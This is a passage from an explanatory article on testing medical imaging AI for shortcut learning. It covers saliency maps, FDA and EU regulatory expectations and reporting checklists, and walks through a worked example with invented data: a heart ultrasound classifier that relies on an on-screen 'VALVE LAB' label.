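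The strongest counterargument comes from the covid-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues. Because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, they concluded that external testing alone may fail to detect a bad model and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence shows that error rates can miss a model's reliance on shortcuts. But the decisive results came from swapping the markers and moving the shoulders in the images, and the maps mainly suggested what to edit. This gives developers a good reason to compute maps, but it doesn't support showing them to doctors as a reason to trust a diagnosis, so the argument of Ghassemi and colleagues stands on that point.

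### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026. The draft contains non-binding recommendations and is marked "Not for implementation". FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for topics it will finish as resources allow.

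*AI as health care*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the draft expects developers to explain their model's architecture openly, validate its performance and safety across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the product after release. The draft also has appendices on usability evaluation and on model cards, which are short summaries of what a model does and how well it does it. A saliency map could illustrate a submission, but it would not meet the draft's expectations about performance.

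FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes changes to a model before making them. A retrained network can rely on a shortcut cue that the earlier version did not use, so a sensible plan would repeat the intervention tests after each retraining.

The European Union's AI Act contains transparency requirements, but transparency differs from explainability. The review *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses "transparency" for how clear, reproducible and justified a process is, and "explainability" for explanations that physicians can understand. A developer can openly document data, tests and known failures without producing a heat map. Cinà and colleagues think the field may be too immature for rules that demand particular explanation techniques. They suggest that regulators instead allow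 such techniques and ask developers to justify their choice.

Reporting guidelines are checklists for researchers writing articles and are not legally binding. CLAIM, a 2020 checklist for AI in medical imaging, has one item on describing explanation methods, such as saliency maps, and how researchers validated them, and a separate item on testing with external data. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for clinical prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

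### A test sequence for the stenosis classifier

The invented hospital now wants to know whether its classifier depends on the words "VALVE LAB". The team first writes down the falsifiable hypothesis that editing the label changes the stenosis score, on average, by at least 0.05 more than a control edit does. It also chooses the edits and clips in advance. If a few maps suggested the hypothesis, the team tests it on other clips, because a chance pattern will often look convincing when tested on the clips where it was first noticed.

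Next, the team computes maps for all 600 test clips, including those the classifier got wrong. With 1,600 optimisation steps and a single preservation ratio of 5 percent, STEP needs 960,000 forward and backward passes. The team counts a label as highlighted if the mask covers at least half of it. Suppose this happens in 30 of the 150 clips that have the label. This is enough to suspect that the classifier uses the label, but not to estimate how often, because a smooth preservation mask can leave out a label that matters.

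The team then edits all 600 clips. It erases the label where there is one and inserts it where there is none. The text lies on a plain black background outside the ultrasound image, so black is a natural filling and the team doesn't have to rely on the assumptions behind inpainted tissue. As a control, it erases another text of the same size from the labelled clips, and inserts the words "LEVEL TWO" into the others, in the same corner, typeface and brightness. These are invented average scores:

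| Clips | Original score | Label edited | Control edit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with stenosis and the label | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 | −0.21 |
| 50 without stenosis, with the label | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| 50 with stenosis, without the label | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.75 | +0.16 |
| 400 without stenosis or the label | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.09 | +0.20 |

The label changes the score by far more than 0.05 in every group, and the control edits barely change it, so the classifier uses the label. It also uses something else, because without a label the stenosis clips score 0.74 and the healthy ones only 0.08. The table doesn't show whether that is the valve. Freezing or replacing the valve, with its own control edit, would test this.

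Averages can hide rare but serious effects, so the team also looks at individual clips. An average change of 0.01 could mean that every score moved slightly, or that one patient in 80 went from 0.90 to 0.10. The team should report how many scores crossed the decision threshold. It should also use several control texts, because a single one might resemble something in the training data.

The hospital then blanks out everything outside the ultrasound image and retrains the classifier. The label can no longer affect the score, but the new network may depend more heavily on the specialist room's zoom setting. To test this, the team enlarges ward clips to the specialist room's usual zoom and, as a control, slightly shrinks the same clips. If the stenosis score rises only when the clips are enlarged, the retrained network is using zoom as a shortcut in place of the label.

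External validation comes last, and the team fixes the network and its decision threshold before the new data arrive. The team looks for a hospital that scans all its heart patients in the same rooms and at the same zoom. A hospital with its own valve clinic and similar habits would be easier to find, but the shortcut could still work there. For estimating sensitivity, the number of patients with the disease matters more than the total. If the classifier detects 34 of 40 severe cases, its sensitivity is 85 percent, with a simple 95 percent interval of about 74 to 96 percent. With 170 of 200, the interval is about 80 to 90 percent. If sensitivity is much lower than at the original hospital, the team should check for differences in machines and disease severity before attributing the drop to another shortcut.
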